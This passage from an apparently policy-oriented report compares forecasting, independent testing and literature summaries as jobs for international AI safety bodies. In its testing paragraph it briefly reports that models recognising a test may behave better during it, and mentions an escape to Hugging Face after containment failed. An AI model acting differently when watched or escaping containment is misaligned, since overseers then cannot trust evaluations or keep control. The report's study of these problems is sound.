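The people who run these bodies and those who use them disagree about which job should come first. Supporters of forecasting point out that laws take years to write and then apply to models that did not exist when the drafting began. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and got its full powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The negotiators who settled on the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in late 2023 were in effect predicting that it would continue to identify the models that mattered. Only a few models had passed it then. Many more have passed it since, and developers have learned to improve models without making the original training so much larger. Supporters argue that lawmakers make forecasts with or without help, so they would do better to make them openly and track their accuracy.

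The main objection to long-range forecasts is that they have a poor record on dates, as the studies by Mullins and Fye found. An international panel also has a political reason to avoid them. A conspicuous failure would give hostile governments an excuse to dismiss everything else the panel wrote, and experts from dozens of countries would struggle to agree on a date. The 2026 International AI Safety Report accordingly leaves open whether progress to 2030 will slow, reach a plateau or accelerate. That range honestly reflects the uncertainty, but it covers almost every outcome, so a minister can't use it to decide which one to prepare for. The OECD's four scenarios have the same limitation unless someone attaches probabilities to them. One of the British scenarios, "AI Disappoints", is already much less plausible because the models of late 2026 can do far more than it allowed for.

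Testing has the best record of getting somebody to act. It answers a narrow question, such as whether a model helps people make a weapon, while the developer can still change the product, and officials do not have to rely on the company's word. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit independent evaluators and help pay for them. "Entirely" is too strong, given what the British and American testers have found, but those testers also depend on companies inviting them.

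A test can miss what a model is able to do. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that the estimated cyber risk of a model depends on how much computing power the testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails after a hundred dollars' worth of attempts might succeed after ten thousand dollars' worth. This is a serious problem for a centre with $10 million a year, because a criminal gang or a foreign government could spend more on a single target than the centre spends on a model. Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it. The escape to Hugging Face also showed that a test can cause harm if containment fails.

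Those who favour summaries reply that a test result covers one model on one day, and that few officials can tell whether two laboratories' results are comparable. Somebody has to read the whole literature and separate what is well established from what a single team has claimed. Most UN members have no testing institute and little prospect of access to an unreleased model, so a shared summary may be their only advice that does not come from a company or a rival government. Leaving recommendations out of the summaries makes it possible for so many countries to take part.

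The case for summaries is strongest where governments have failed to act because they lack agreed facts, which is probably true of many smaller countries. It is not true of the United States, which voted against the UN panel before seeing any of its findings and has its own centre to tell it what the models can do. The case is also weaker now that several bodies summarise much of the same research, often with help from the same experts.

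*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed their initiative. The EU supports it, although Virkkunen acknowledged that the United States opposes international regulation. Without American support, the new body would have no right to enter the leading laboratories, just as the UN panel has none, and would have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.
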